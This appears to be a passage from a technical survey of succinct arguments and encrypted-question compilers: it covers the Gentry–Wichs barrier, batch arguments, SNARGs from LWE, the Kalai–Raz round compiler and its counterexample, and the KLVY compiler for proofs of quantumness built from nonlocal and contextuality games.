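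### The Gentry–Wichs barrier

In 2011, Gentry and Wichs found a different obstacle that applies to succinct arguments whether or not they use encrypted questions. They considered arguments in which the prover sends one short message and may choose the statement after seeing the verifier's public key or other public parameters. They showed that, if some NP problems are sufficiently hard, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove such an argument sound for NP in general. Their proof, like that of the later result on short spooky-free encodings, relies on an unbounded cheater that an efficient algorithm can imitate.

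The barrier does not apply if the prover must choose the statement before seeing the public parameters, if the security proof inspects the cheater's program, or if the problem is not hard enough. Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that the barrier rules out ℓ-bit proofs only for problems that remain hard for algorithms running in time about 2^ℓ. Many useful NP problems are easier than that, even though their witnesses are long.

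### Batches and computations with little memory

One way to handle witnesses is to prove many NP statements together. In 2017, Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai published a two-message argument for such batches that can use any PIR scheme with ordinary polynomial security. The prover must choose the statements in advance. The communication grows with the length of one witness rather than the total length of all of them. A batch is easier to handle than a single long NP statement because, in the analysis, one whole witness can be read together with a few wires. That witness determines the correct value of every wire in the check of its statement.

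Badrinarayanan and colleagues extended the method to nondeterministic computations that use little memory. One example is subset-sum, which asks whether some of N given numbers add up to a target. The witness has N bits, one for each number, but a program that goes through the numbers once only has to remember the running total. For a million 100-bit numbers, the witness has a million bits and the total has at most 120.

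Since such a program reads each witness bit only once, the analysis does not need a correct value. A memory state counts as accepting if some choice of the remaining witness bits leads from it to acceptance. The analysis then works backwards from the output. For example, no subset of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 adds up to the target 13.

| Point in the computation | Running totals from which 13 is still reachable |
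|---|---|
| After all three numbers | 13 |
| Before 9 | 4, 13 |
| Before 5 | 4, 8, 13 |
| Before 3 | 1, 4, 5, 8, 10, 13 |

The provers claim that the total ends at 13. If a step fits the program and the state after it is accepting, the state before it must be accepting too. Applying this to every step, from the last back to the first, shows that the starting total must be in the last row. But the program starts at 0, which is not in that row, so at least one condition must fail with noticeable probability. If 0 were in the last row, a real witness would exist and the statement would be true.

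The analysis requires reading the whole memory at two successive steps, so the communication is polynomial in the memory size S. The verifier's time is n times a polylogarithmic factor in the running time T, plus a polynomial in S. An honest prover who knows the witness needs only time polynomial in T. Converting the problem into a deterministic computation and using the 2014 construction would also work, but the prover's time would grow with 2^S.

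The encryption must be stronger than in the batch result because the reduction needs time about 2^S to test whether a state is accepting, and the encryption has to withstand attacks that run that long. Badrinarayanan and colleagues therefore assume PIR with sub-exponential security. In return, the prover may choose the statement after seeing the public key. The Gentry–Wichs barrier implies that the same kind of proof could not reduce the communication by much. For subset-sum with ℓ-bit numbers, it rules out messages much shorter than ℓ.

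### Proofs that anyone can check

All of these arguments require the verifier to keep the decryption keys secret. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin removed this restriction in 2021 by building a batch argument for NP from LWE that anyone can check, and used it to obtain publicly checkable arguments for all of P. Kalai, Vaikuntanathan and Zhang, in *Somewhere Statistical Soundness, Post-Quantum Security, and SNARGs*, independently found a similar conversion that keeps much of the BMW compiler.

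They begin with Kilian's argument, in which the prover hashes a PCP and then opens the entries that the verifier names. They use a hash function whose public key contains a few positions but reveals nothing about them. The hash value fixes the PCP's entries at these positions, and someone with a trapdoor can extract those entries. Hashing a PCP with this key amounts to answering PIR requests for the entries, so the first two messages of Kilian's argument are the two messages of the BMW compiler.

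In the BMW compiler, the verifier would now decrypt the entries and check them. In the new argument, the prover adds a batch argument that replaces this step, so nobody decrypts the entries. The batch argument claims that, for every set of positions the PCP verifier might choose, there are entries consistent with the hash value that would pass the check. If the original statement is false, no-signalling soundness implies that the entries at the hidden positions almost always fail, so the batch contains a false statement, which the prover cannot prove.

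The conversion keeps the compiler's encrypted queries and the no-signalling PCP, but the secret keys appear only in the security proof. It works for any problem that has a suitable no-signalling PCP. Such problems include everything in P and, assuming sub-exponential security, problems solvable by nondeterministic computations with little memory.

### Succinct arguments for all of NP

Cryptographers have constructed succinct arguments for all of NP in the random oracle model, from knowledge assumptions, and from indistinguishability obfuscation. Mathialagan and colleagues point out that no known construction both relies on standard assumptions and would withstand quantum computers. In *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs*, Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024) constructed arguments from LWE for every NP problem whose false statements have proofs of falsehood in propositional logic. The argument's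 length grows only polylogarithmically with the length of the propositional proof, but the public parameters grow with the memory needed to check that proof.

*Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) then gave a candidate SNARG for all of NP, built from homomorphic encryption and batch arguments. Its method can turn an argument that only the key holder can check into one that anyone can check, provided that one can prove in propositional logic that honest proofs always pass. The BMW compiler produces arguments that only the key holder can check, so this result made it relevant to NP again.

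Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind Mathialagan's talk, observed that the linear program rules out a suitable PCP only if the PCP has moderate length. If the PCP has exponentially many entries, the linear program is so large that solving it is no faster than trying every witness. The prover could never write out such a PCP, but it doesn't have to if it can compute any single entry from the witness.

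The Hadamard PCP has this property. For a witness of 100 bits, the prover lists the bits and the products of all pairs, 5,050 bits in total. Each query selects some of these bits, and the answer is their XOR. There are 2⁵⁰⁵⁰ possible queries, but the prover can answer any of them in about 5,050 steps. The queries are long, so the public parameters are long too, but each answer is a single bit. Because the answer is an XOR, the encryption only needs to support addition.

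Devadas and colleagues need only a weak form of soundness for this PCP. For every false statement and every no-signalling strategy, there must be some set of queries on which the strategy fails with at least inverse-polynomial probability. They proved that no strategy can pass every test with certainty, but this doesn't rule out an extremely small probability of failure.

A no-signalling strategy that passes the PCP's consistency tests is a weighted sum of correctly encoded witnesses, with weights that add up to 1. The remaining difficulty is that some weights may be negative. If none were, the strategy would be a random choice among these encodings. Each encoding would fail at least one test, so some test would fail with probability at least one over the number of tests.

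The PR box can be written as a combination of local strategies in which one weight is negative. Four of the strategies each win the CHSH game on three rows and lose on the fourth, and the losing row is different for each. These four have weight 1/2 each, and the strategy in which both players answer with independent coin tosses has weight −1, so the weights add up to 1. On every row, the three winning strategies contribute 3/2 and the coin tosses contribute −1/2, which gives a winning probability of 1.

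To limit such cancellation, Devadas and colleagues rely on a conjecture about polynomials in variables that take the values 1 and −1. If a polynomial f is 0 wherever the polynomials p₁, …, pₜ are all 0, then f can be written as p₁q₁ + … + pₜqₜ for some polynomials q₁, …, qₜ. The conjecture states that, for a particular family of pᵢ, some choice of the qᵢ has coefficients whose total size is at most polynomially larger than that of f's coefficients. If it is true, succinct arguments for all of NP follow from LWE, or from either of two standard assumptions about groups. The prover would have to choose the statement before seeing the public parameters, so the result would not contradict the Gentry–Wichs barrier.

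## The same method applied to the rounds of a single-prover proof

Encrypting the questions can also reduce the number of rounds in a single-prover proof. In an interactive proof with many rounds, the prover has to answer each challenge before the next one arrives, so no answer can depend on a later challenge. This limits a cheating prover much as keeping provers in separate rooms limits them in a multi-prover proof. In 2009, Kalai and Raz proposed sending all the challenges at once and relying on encryption to stop the prover from using later challenges in earlier answers.

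Their compiler works for public-coin proofs, in which the verifier's challenges are just random bits. The verifier can therefore draw them all before seeing any replies.

### One ciphertext for each round

Suppose the original proof has k rounds. In round i the verifier sends a random challenge αᵢ and the prover replies with βᵢ. Dwork and colleagues state the compiler as follows:

1. The verifier draws α₁, …, αₖ.
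2. For each i, it generates a fresh pair of keys and encrypts the whole list α₁, …, αᵢ under the i-th public key. It sends all the public keys and ciphertexts in one message.
3. For each i, the prover takes the program that an honest prover would use in round i and evaluates it homomorphically on the i-th ciphertext. It sends back the k encrypted replies.
4. The verifier decrypts the replies and accepts if the original verifier would accept the conversation α₁, β₁, …, αₖ, βₖ.

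The i-th ciphertext repeats the earlier challenges because the honest prover's i-th reply may depend on all of them. With k rounds of one-bit challenges, the first message therefore contains k(k + 1)/2 encrypted bits, or 500,500 when k = 1,000. If γ is the maximum length of a key or an encrypted bit, the total communication is proportional to k²γ.

The PIR form needs only k retrievals, so its total communication is k times that of one retrieval. But the prover's table for a round doubles in size with each challenge bit its reply could depend on, so this form is feasible only if each reply depends on few challenge bits.

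### Rounds as provers

Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that this is the BMW compiler applied to a proof with k provers, where the i-th prover receives the first i challenges. Such a proof is sound against every no-signalling strategy, so the no-signalling repair applies to it.

To see why, take any no-signalling strategy for the k provers. The first i provers do not receive αᵢ₊₁ or any later challenge, so the joint distribution of their answers cannot depend on those challenges. A single prover in the original conversation can therefore imitate the strategy. In round i it knows α₁, …, αᵢ and its own earlier replies, and it draws βᵢ from the strategy's distribution for the i-th answer conditional on those challenges and replies. The resulting conversation has the same distribution as under the strategy, so no-signalling provers succeed no more often than a single cheating prover can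 in the original proof.

The imitation may take exponential time, so the original protocol must be sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Kilian's argument is not, because such a prover can find hash collisions. Aiello and colleagues had tried to compress Kilian's argument, whereas Kalai and Raz start from a proof.

### A commitment that copies the challenge

Dwork and colleagues showed that semantic security alone does not make this compiler sound. Their counterexample is a short protocol for a statement that is always false, so the verifier should never accept:

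1. The prover picks a string x of n bits and commits to it by sending a public key of its own and an encryption of x under that key.
2. The verifier sends a random string y of n bits.
3. The prover opens the commitment by revealing x and the randomness it used for the encryption.
4. The verifier repeats the encryption. It accepts if the result matches the commitment and x = y.

Assume that under any public key, each ciphertext can come from only one combination of message and randomness. The commitment then fixes x before the verifier draws y, so even a prover with unlimited computing power wins with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, that is less than one in 10³⁰.

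In the compiled protocol, the verifier sends two public keys in its only message, together with a ciphertext c that encrypts y under the second key. The first key is for the prover's commitment, which comes before any challenge. A cheating prover can't read y, but it can use c as its commitment:

| Reply | What the cheating prover sends | What the verifier gets by decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| First | The second public key and c, encrypted under the first public key | A commitment that contains y |
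| Second | Encryptions, under the second public key, of y and of the randomness used to make c | A valid opening of that commitment |

The verifier finds that the committed string equals its own and accepts every time. The prover can produce the first reply with ordinary encryption. For the second, it already has c, an encryption of y, but it also needs an encryption of the randomness used to produce c, which most schemes aren't designed to provide.

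But one can modify any scheme to append to each ciphertext an encryption, under the same public key, of the randomness used to create it. Decryption ignores the appended part. The modified scheme is still semantically secure, because the appended part uses fresh randomness and nobody can efficiently distinguish it from an encryption of zeros.

In a variant of the attack that needs no such modification, the prover opens its commitment by revealing the secret key, and the verifier uses that key to decrypt it. A ciphertext may then have several openings, but at most one per secret key. If secret keys have 1,000 bits and the strings have 1,100, the prover still wins the original protocol with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To cheat in the compiled protocol, the prover needs an encryption of the second secret key under the second public key.

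The FHE schemes known in 2016 included this encryption in the public key. Each homomorphic operation increases the errors in a ciphertext, and decryption fails if they grow too large. Gentry's bootstrapping technique prevents this by running the decryption program homomorphically, which produces a new ciphertext with a smaller error. The program needs the secret key as an input, so the public key has to include it in encrypted form, and the cheating prover copies it from there. Dwork and colleagues therefore conclude that the compiler is insecure with all the concrete FHE schemes known at the time. It also fails with PIR built directly from such a scheme.

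Unlike the attack on the colouring test, this attack does not compute jointly on ciphertexts under different keys. It works because the prover's first reply is long enough to contain a public key and a ciphertext, which makes the answers no-signalling only in the computational sense. A single prover in the original conversation could not imitate these answers, because it would have to commit to y before receiving it.

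### Keys chosen to outlast a search

Kalai and Raz avoid this problem by choosing the encryption after the proof. They set the security parameter t to at least ℓ, the total number of bits exchanged in the original proof, and assume PIR that withstands attackers of size 2^(t³). Queries encrypted this securely are too long to fit in any reply of the original proof.

Their soundness proof changes the compiled protocol back into the original proof, one round at a time. Suppose a cheating prover gets a false statement accepted with probability ε in the compiled protocol, and the original proof has soundness error s. In the version by Dwork and colleagues, pᵢ is the verifier's acceptance probability in an experiment that runs the compiled protocol, decrypts the replies, and keeps only the first i rounds. The experiment then continues as in the original proof, with fresh random challenges and the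 best possible replies.

With i = 0 this is just the original proof, so p₀ is at most s. With i = k it is the compiled protocol, so pₖ = ε. Somewhere in between, the probability must rise by at least (ε − s)/k in a single step. An attacker can use that step to learn something about the hidden challenge αᵢ:

1. It runs the cheating prover on the encrypted challenges. It holds the secret keys for the rounds before i, but not for round i or later rounds, whose ciphertexts all contain αᵢ.
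2. It decrypts the first i − 1 replies.
3. It receives a bit that is either αᵢ or a fresh random bit, and uses it as the challenge for round i.
4. It completes the conversation with the best possible replies and outputs 1 if the verifier accepts.

If the bit is fresh, the attacker outputs 1 with probability exactly pᵢ₋₁. If the bit is αᵢ, the probability is at least pᵢ, because the best reply in round i is at least as good as the cheating prover's. The attacker can therefore distinguish αᵢ from a random bit, although the encryption is supposed to hide it.

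The last step takes time polynomial in 2^(t²), because Kalai and Raz find the best replies by trying every way the conversation could continue. For t = 100, the search takes on the scale of 2^10,000 steps, but the PIR is assumed to be secure against attackers of size 2^1,000,000. Under this assumption, the compiled argument has soundness error at most s + 2^(−t²) against provers of size up to 2^t.

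Every problem in PSPACE has a public-coin interactive proof, so it also has a two-message argument of polynomial length. The honest prover needs time exponential in ℓ, so soundness against polynomial-time cheating provers would mean little. The verifier can set t to ℓ³, which makes the argument sound against provers of size 2^(ℓ³), far more than the honest prover needs.

Kalai and Raz also applied the compiler to proofs that combine a fixed string with a short conversation. The string encodes a solution, and the verifier reads only a few of its bits. Compressing the conversation gives a PCP that the prover writes after receiving a public key and that is sound only against bounded provers. They call this a probabilistically checkable argument. For a formula of size n with v variables, the argument's length is polynomial in v and t, even if n is much larger. Fortnow and Santhanam had shown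 that ordinary PCPs are very unlikely to be this short.

### A verifier with little memory

The search over continuations is the only step in the reduction that takes exponential time. Dwork and colleagues replaced it with an efficient calculation for public-coin verifiers whose memory is logarithmic in the input length n.

A memory of 20 bits has about a million possible states. Over 100 rounds, this gives about 100 million combinations of round and state. With one bit sent in each direction per round, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible conversations. But two conversations that leave the verifier in the same state after the same round have the same possible continuations, so it is enough to find the best reply once for each state in each round.

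The calculation starts at the end. A final state has value 1 if the verifier accepts in it and 0 if it rejects. The value of an earlier state is the highest acceptance probability that any prover can achieve from there. Suppose the values for round i + 1 are known, and that a particular state in round i leads to states with these values:

| Challenge | Value after reply 0 | Value after reply 1 | Best reply |
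|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The prover sees the challenge before replying, so it can get 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. The two challenges are equally likely, so the value of this state is (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 5/8. Working backwards through all the rounds gives the best reply in every state, in time polynomial in n. Public coins matter because they let anyone who has seen the conversation so far work out the verifier's current state.

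If the attacker does this calculation instead of the search, it runs in polynomial time whenever the cheating prover does. Ordinary semantic security then makes the attacker's advantage negligible, so ε exceeds s by at most k times a negligible amount. The keys no longer have to be longer than the conversation.

The commitment protocol falls outside the theorem because its verifier must remember the commitment and y, which do not fit in logarithmic memory. The prover's best reply is also hard to compute. Given someone else's commitment that happens to contain y, the best reply is to open it, which would require breaking the encryption.

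The backward calculation also limits what the theorem can achieve. It finds the value of the verifier's starting state in polynomial time, and that value shows whether any prover could succeed and therefore whether the statement is true. Condon, and Fortnow and Sipser, had used similar arguments to show that such proofs exist only for problems in P. The theorem therefore cannot give arguments for all of NP unless P equals NP.

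### Two-message arguments for shallow circuits

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had already published a suitable proof in 2008, and *Delegating Computation* (2017) is the full version. The prover starts with a claim about a circuit's output and reduces it to a claim about the layer below, continuing down to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check itself. The communication is proportional to the circuit's depth, up to polylogarithmic factors in its size.

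This is efficient for problems in NC, which have circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. Adding a million numbers, for instance, takes almost a million additions, but only 20 layers if one adds the numbers in pairs. The circuits must also be regular enough for a program with logarithmic memory to generate them, so that the verifier doesn't have to read the whole circuit.

The protocol uses public coins and a verifier with logarithmic memory, and each of the prover's replies depends on only O(log n) challenge bits, so the PIR tables have polynomial size. Compiling the protocol gives a two-message argument for NC with polylogarithmic communication, apart from the PIR overhead. The prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier's running time is n times a polynomial in the depth and the security parameter. For the same protocol, Kalai and Raz's earlier analysis required PIR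 with at least quasi-polynomial security. Dwork and colleagues needed only polynomial security, and they describe their result as the first succinct two-message argument from a standard assumption of this kind.

They suggest using it to prove that a search has failed. A successful search is easy to verify because the searcher can show what it found, but a member of a Bitcoin mining pool may have tried four billion values without finding one that works. A circuit can test all of them in parallel and combine the results in 32 further layers, so the proof is short. Dwork and colleagues regard this as an illustration rather than a practical proposal.

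In the same year, Brakerski and colleagues used their no-signalling proof to cover all of P, not just NC, also from PIR with polynomial security. The compiler for rounds is still used for protocols with special requirements. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adapt the circuit protocol to complex numbers that both parties round. The verifier accepts an honest prover if the claimed output is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact one, and rejects with high probability if the distance exceeds a larger threshold Δ.

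If the prover computed each reply from its earlier rounded messages, the reply could depend on many more challenge bits, which would make the PIR tables too large. Das and colleagues therefore fix the order of operations and the rounding rules, and compute every reply afresh from the O(log S) challenge bits it depends on, where S is the circuit's size. They use the original Kalai–Raz analysis, so they assume PIR with more than polynomial security. Their guarantee covers one use of the encrypted challenges, for a computation chosen independently of them. Only the verifier who holds the secret information can check the proof.

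## The KLVY compiler: asking one device both players' questions in turn

The compilers described so far send all the verifier's questions in a single message and deal with provers that are ordinary computers. In *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game* (2022), Kalai, Lombardi, Vaikuntanathan and Yang used encrypted questions to test whether a remote machine is a quantum computer. Their method is called the KLVY compiler, after their initials.

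A test of this kind, or proof of quantumness, is a protocol in which some efficient quantum device succeeds noticeably more often than any efficient classical one. The verifier, which has only a classical computer, could ask the device to factor a 2,048-bit number, but that would take 20 million qubits (quantum bits), according to a 2021 estimate. Google and others have instead used devices to sample from distributions that seem hard to imitate, but a classical computer needs exponential time to check the samples.

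Nonlocal games avoid both problems. Two players need only one pair of entangled qubits to win the CHSH game with probability 0.854, and the referee can easily check their answers. But the classical limit of 0.75 applies only to players who can't communicate, and a single device can use both questions to choose each answer.

### Four messages

For a game with two players, the compiled protocol has four messages:

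1. The verifier draws the questions x and y as in the original game, encrypts x under a fresh key and sends the ciphertext.
2. The prover replies with a ciphertext that should contain Alice's answer a.
3. The verifier sends y unencrypted.
4. The prover replies with Bob's answer b, also unencrypted.

The verifier then decrypts a and applies the rule of the original game.

The prover cannot use y to choose a, because y has not arrived. It should not be able to use x to choose b, because it has x only in encrypted form. The order is essential because a classical prover that knew y from the start could win the compiled CHSH game every time. It would homomorphically compute an encryption of x AND y, send that as Alice's answer, and later answer b = 0.

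With k players, the verifier sends each player's question in turn and waits for the answer before sending the next, so there are 2k messages. It encrypts every question except the last, each under its own key. It can send the last question unencrypted because the prover has already sent all the other answers.

### Playing Alice under encryption

An honest quantum device prepares the entangled pair and measures one qubit for Alice's answer and the other for Bob's. Alice's measurement depends on x, which the device cannot read. Performing it therefore requires quantum homomorphic encryption, which lets a quantum computer run a quantum program on encrypted data. Mahadev and Brakerski each published such a scheme in 2018. The key, the encrypted question and the encrypted answer are ordinary strings of bits, so the verifier needs no quantum hardware.

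Mahadev's scheme disguises each qubit with two random bits, one determining whether to flip the qubit's value and the other whether to flip its phase. The device holds the disguised qubit along with classical encryptions of the two bits. To apply any of the simple operations known as Clifford gates, it acts directly on the disguised qubit and then homomorphically updates the two encrypted bits. Alice's part in CHSH also requires one Toffoli gate, which is harder. For this gate, the device has to carry out three operations that each flip one qubit depending on another, but only if a certain bit is 1, and it has that bit only in encrypted form.

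The usual correctness condition for encryption is too weak here. Alice's answer in CHSH, taken alone, is a fair coin toss. A scheme that returned an encrypted coin toss unrelated to her qubit would give her answer a the right distribution, but Bob's answer b would be independent of it, and the device would win only half the time. Kalai and colleagues therefore require "correctness with auxiliary input". When a program is evaluated homomorphically on part A of an entangled state and leaves part B alone, the decrypted answer and the state of B together must be almost exactly what they would have been if the program had run on unencrypted data. This holds for any scheme that decrypts correctly, evaluates circuits gate by gate, and leaves alone any qubits a gate doesn't act on, as both 2018 schemes do.

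After the device has sent Alice's encrypted answer, Bob's qubit is in one of four states:

| x | a | Angle of Bob's qubit | Winning b if y = 0 | Winning b if y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 45° | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 135° | 1 | 0 |

The device doesn't know which row applies. It measures the qubit at 22.5° if y = 0 and at −22.5° if y = 1, and in every case it does as well as separated quantum players, up to a negligible error.

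Bob's qubit does not reveal x to someone who doesn't know a, because an equal mixture of 0° and 90° looks the same under every measurement as an equal mixture of 45° and 135°.

### Copying a classical prover

After its first reply, a classical prover's memory is a string of bits, so anyone who runs the prover can copy it. They can then continue from one copy with y = 0 and from the other with y = 1, and get both answers, b(0) and b(1). *Simple Tests of Quantumness Also Certify Qubits* (Brakerski, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to give a short proof of the classical limit for CHSH.

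To win when y = 0, the prover needs b(0) = a. To win when y = 1, it needs b(1) = a XOR x. If x = 0, a table with two equal entries may therefore win for both values of y, while a table with two different entries wins for exactly one. If x = 1, it is the other way round. Let p₀ be the probability that the two entries are equal when the verifier encrypted 0, and p₁ the same probability when it encrypted 1. Since y is a fair coin toss,

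Pr[win | x = 0] ≤ p₀ + (1 − p₀)/2 = 1/2 + p₀/2

Pr[win | x = 1] ≤ (1 − p₁) + p₁/2 = 1 − p₁/2

and the average of the two is

Pr[win] ≤ 3/4 + (p₀ − p₁)/4.

An efficient classical prover that wins with probability noticeably above 3/4 could be used to break the encryption. An attacker who receives an encryption of 0 or 1 can run the prover up to its first reply, copy its state, ask both values of y, and guess 0 if the two answers are equal and 1 otherwise. The guess is correct with probability 1/2 + (p₀ − p₁)/2, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the answers are equal when the encrypted bit is 0 and 1. If the prover wins 80% of its games, p₀ − p₁ is at least 0.2, so the attacker guesses correctly at least 60% of the time. If a classical prover won as often as the honest quantum device, the attacker would guess correctly about 71% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the secret key,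 because it never decrypts a. If the encryption is semantically secure, an efficient classical prover therefore wins with probability at most 3/4 plus a negligible amount.

The same attack fails against the honest quantum device. Measuring Bob's qubit for y = 0 leaves it at 22.5° or 112.5°. The measurement for y = 1 is at an angle 45° away, so its result is a fair coin toss, and comparing the two answers reveals nothing about x. The attacker can't copy the qubit beforehand either, because such copying is impossible in quantum mechanics. The device can therefore win with probability above 3/4 without breaking the encryption.

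The encryption in this test only has to withstand classical attackers, because a quantum device that wins by breaking it should pass anyway. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest looking for suitable schemes based on factoring or discrete logarithms, which quantum computers can solve efficiently.

### The theorem for other games

Kalai and colleagues proved two bounds for any game with classical value v and quantum value v\* whose best quantum players are efficient. Some efficient quantum prover wins the compiled game with probability at least v\*, up to a negligible error, and no efficient classical prover wins it with probability noticeably above v. The encryption must support the program of every player except the last.

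For CHSH it was enough to compare two bits. In general, the proof turns a classical cheating prover P into a local strategy for the original game:

1. Before the game, Alice and Bob encrypt an arbitrary question x′, give it to P and record its reply. They share this record.
2. When Bob receives y, he continues the recorded run with y and gives P's answer.
3. When Alice receives x, she works out which answer would win most often against Bob's strategy, averaged over the values of y that can accompany x. She gives that answer.

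If x′ equals x, the players do at least as well as P, because the answer inside P's ciphertext is among those that Alice considers. If x′ is a different question, they must do almost as well, because otherwise an attacker could tell which question a ciphertext contained by playing the game and seeing how often the players win. So P wins at most negligibly more often than local players can.

The attacker has to carry out Alice's search itself by trying all her possible answers, and to compare them it needs a stored sample of Bob's questions for each of her possible questions. The attacker's size grows in proportion to the number of Alice's questions times the number of her answers, which is 2^(|x| + |a|) if the question has |x| bits and the answer |a| bits. This factor is 4 for CHSH. With questions and answers of 20 bits each, it is about a trillion, and the encryption must resist attacks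 of that size. For k players, the exponent is the sum of the question and answer lengths for every player except the last. If Alice's and Bob's questions are independent, one sample of Bob's questions works for all of hers, so the attacker's size no longer depends on how many questions she has.

The table below gives the limits for several small games, ignoring negligible amounts. In the magic square game, Alice fills in one row of a three-by-three grid with bits and Bob fills in one column. Her row must contain an even number of ones and his column an odd number, and they must agree on the bit in the square they share. In the GHZ game, three players each receive a bit, with an even number of ones in total, and the XOR of their answers must be 0 if all three questions are 0, and 1 otherwise.

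| Game | Messages | Classical limit | Honest quantum device |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 4 | 0.750 | 0.854 |
| Two-colouring a ring of three points | 4 | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| Magic square | 4 | 0.889 | 1 |
| GHZ | 6 | 0.750 | 1 |

Repeating the game widens the gap between an honest device's chance of passing the test and a classical prover's. Suppose the verifier plays the compiled CHSH game 1,000 times in succession and requires at least 800 wins. An honest device wins about 854 games on average and a classical prover at most about 750, so the chance that the honest device fails is less than 1%, as is the chance that a classical prover passes.

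Playing all the copies at the same time would keep the protocol at four messages. Repetition of this kind does not always make cheating harder in an argument, but it does here for any two-player game with a quantum advantage, because the repeated protocol is the compiled form of a larger game whose classical value falls exponentially with the number of copies.

### Asking in turn or all at once

Under the BMW compiler, a classical prover with spooky encryption can win CHSH almost every time, so a score of 0.854 would not show that the prover is quantum. Games that are sound against no-signalling players do not help either. Every quantum strategy is no-signalling, so a limit that holds for all no-signalling players also holds for honest quantum players, who therefore cannot show they are quantum by exceeding it.

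One can see where the copying argument fails if the questions arrive together. An attacker who wants to learn x could make Bob's key itself, run the prover once with an encrypted 0 as Bob's question and once with an encrypted 1, and decrypt b(0) and b(1). But Alice's answer may now differ between the two runs. If the prover wins both times, then b(0) = a(0) and b(1) = a(1) XOR x, which gives

b(0) XOR b(1) = a(0) XOR a(1) XOR x.

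If the prover could choose a after seeing y, its answers in the two runs, a(0) and a(1), could differ. The attacker cannot decrypt either one, so it would learn nothing about x. In the KLVY protocol, the prover commits to a before it sees y, so both runs have the same a. The two copies cancel, leaving x.

The KLVY compiler requires more interaction than the BMW compiler, which needs only one message in each direction. The KLVY verifier has to wait for Alice's answer before it reveals Bob's question. Because it sends that question unencrypted, the verifier also needs a new, unpredictable one for every run.

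A hash function can remove the extra messages if Bob's question is uniformly random and independent of Alice's, as in CHSH and the magic square game. The prover hashes its encrypted answer to get Bob's question and sends both answers together. Micali used the same technique to shorten Kilian's argument, and here too the soundness proof needs the random oracle model. The verifier must use many copies of the game at once, because with a single copy a classical prover could keep trying different first replies until the hash gave it a convenient question.

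### Certifying a qubit

Brakerski and colleagues extended the copying argument to any protocol that ends with a random challenge bit from the verifier and a one-bit reply. At that point, each challenge has one correct reply. If no efficient algorithm can predict the XOR of the two correct replies noticeably better than guessing, classical provers succeed with probability at most 3/4 plus a negligible amount. In the compiled CHSH game, this XOR is x.

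They also showed that if a quantum device's success probability is within ε of 0.854, which they proved to be the quantum maximum, its two possible final measurements are within about √ε of a pair that anti-commute. Such measurements behave like those of the honest device, which are 45° apart on a single qubit, so performing one makes the result of the other uniformly random. A verifier with a classical computer can thus establish that the device controls a qubit. Researchers had already used a similar guarantee to generate certified random numbers and to delegate quantum computations, but the protocol that provided it needed a more demanding form of LWE-based cryptography.

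The argument also works without homomorphic encryption. Brakerski and colleagues simplified an earlier test by Kahanamoku-Meyer, Choi, Vazirani and Yao that uses a trapdoor claw-free function. The inputs of such a function f come in pairs u₀ and u₁ with f(u₀) = f(u₁), and only someone with the secret trapdoor can feasibly find both members of a pair. The simplified test has six messages:

1. The verifier sends f, and the prover returns one of its output values. An honest quantum device then holds a superposition of the two matching inputs.
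2. The verifier sends two random strings, r₀ and r₁. The honest device uses them to compute one bit from each input, within the superposition. It then measures all but one of its qubits and returns the result.
3. The verifier sends a challenge bit, and the prover replies with a bit.

The bit computed from u₀ is the XOR of the bits of u₀ at the positions where r₀ has a 1, and likewise for u₁ and r₁. The XOR of the two correct replies equals the XOR of these two bits. Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who can predict this value for random r₀ and r₁ can recover u₀ and u₁. A classical prover that succeeded with probability above 3/4 could therefore be used to find matching inputs. The test needs two more messages than compiled CHSH, but the honest device evaluates the claw-free function only once, while the Toffoli gate in Mahadev's scheme takes three evaluations.

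Merkulov and Arnon (2025), in *Computational Bell Inequalities*, showed how to interpret this protocol as a nonlocal game, although it doesn't start from one. They compute a "virtual" question x and answer a for Alice from the messages before the final challenge, and use the final challenge and reply as Bob's y and b. The proof uses the cryptographic assumption only to show that an efficient prover cannot guess x, which replaces the rule against communication. For a classical prover, the table of copied answers serves as shared randomness.

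Their framework also covers protocols that leak something about the virtual question. If a prover can guess x with probability 1/2 + κ, the copying argument for CHSH gives a classical limit of 3/4 + κ/2. For κ = 0.1 this is 0.80, close to the quantum value of 0.854. Merkulov and Arnon derive other inequalities that account for the leak and distinguish quantum devices from classical ones more effectively.

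### Games with one player

Arora and colleagues adapted the KLVY compiler to contextuality games, which have a single player. The referee asks for a set of measurements that don't disturb one another, and the same measurement can appear in several sets. In a well-known example, five yes-or-no measurements are arranged in a ring. The referee asks for two neighbours, and the player wins if the answers differ. If all the answers are fixed in advance, at least one of the five neighbouring pairs must match, so the player wins with probability at most 0.8. A quantum player can reach 2/√5, or about 0.894.

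This limit assumes that a measurement's fixed answer doesn't depend on which neighbour the referee asks about, and a referee who asks both questions cannot enforce that. In the compiled test for such pairs, the verifier sends one question encrypted, then asks either the same question or its neighbour unencrypted. Repeated questions must get the same answer. A prover that is always consistent passes these checks, which make up half of all runs, so a game with value v becomes a test with success probability (1 + v)/2. For the ring, the classical limit is 0.9, and a quantum device can reach about 0.947. Copying a classical prover after its first reply and asking the copies all the unencrypted questions gives a set of answers fixed in advance.

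The honest quantum device has an additional difficulty here because it must make both measurements on the same system, which is still encrypted after the first one. In a nonlocal game, it can leave Bob's qubit unencrypted. The verifier can't solve this by handing over the decryption key, because the device could then read the first question. Encrypting the second question homomorphically as well would let the device correlate its two answers under the encryption.

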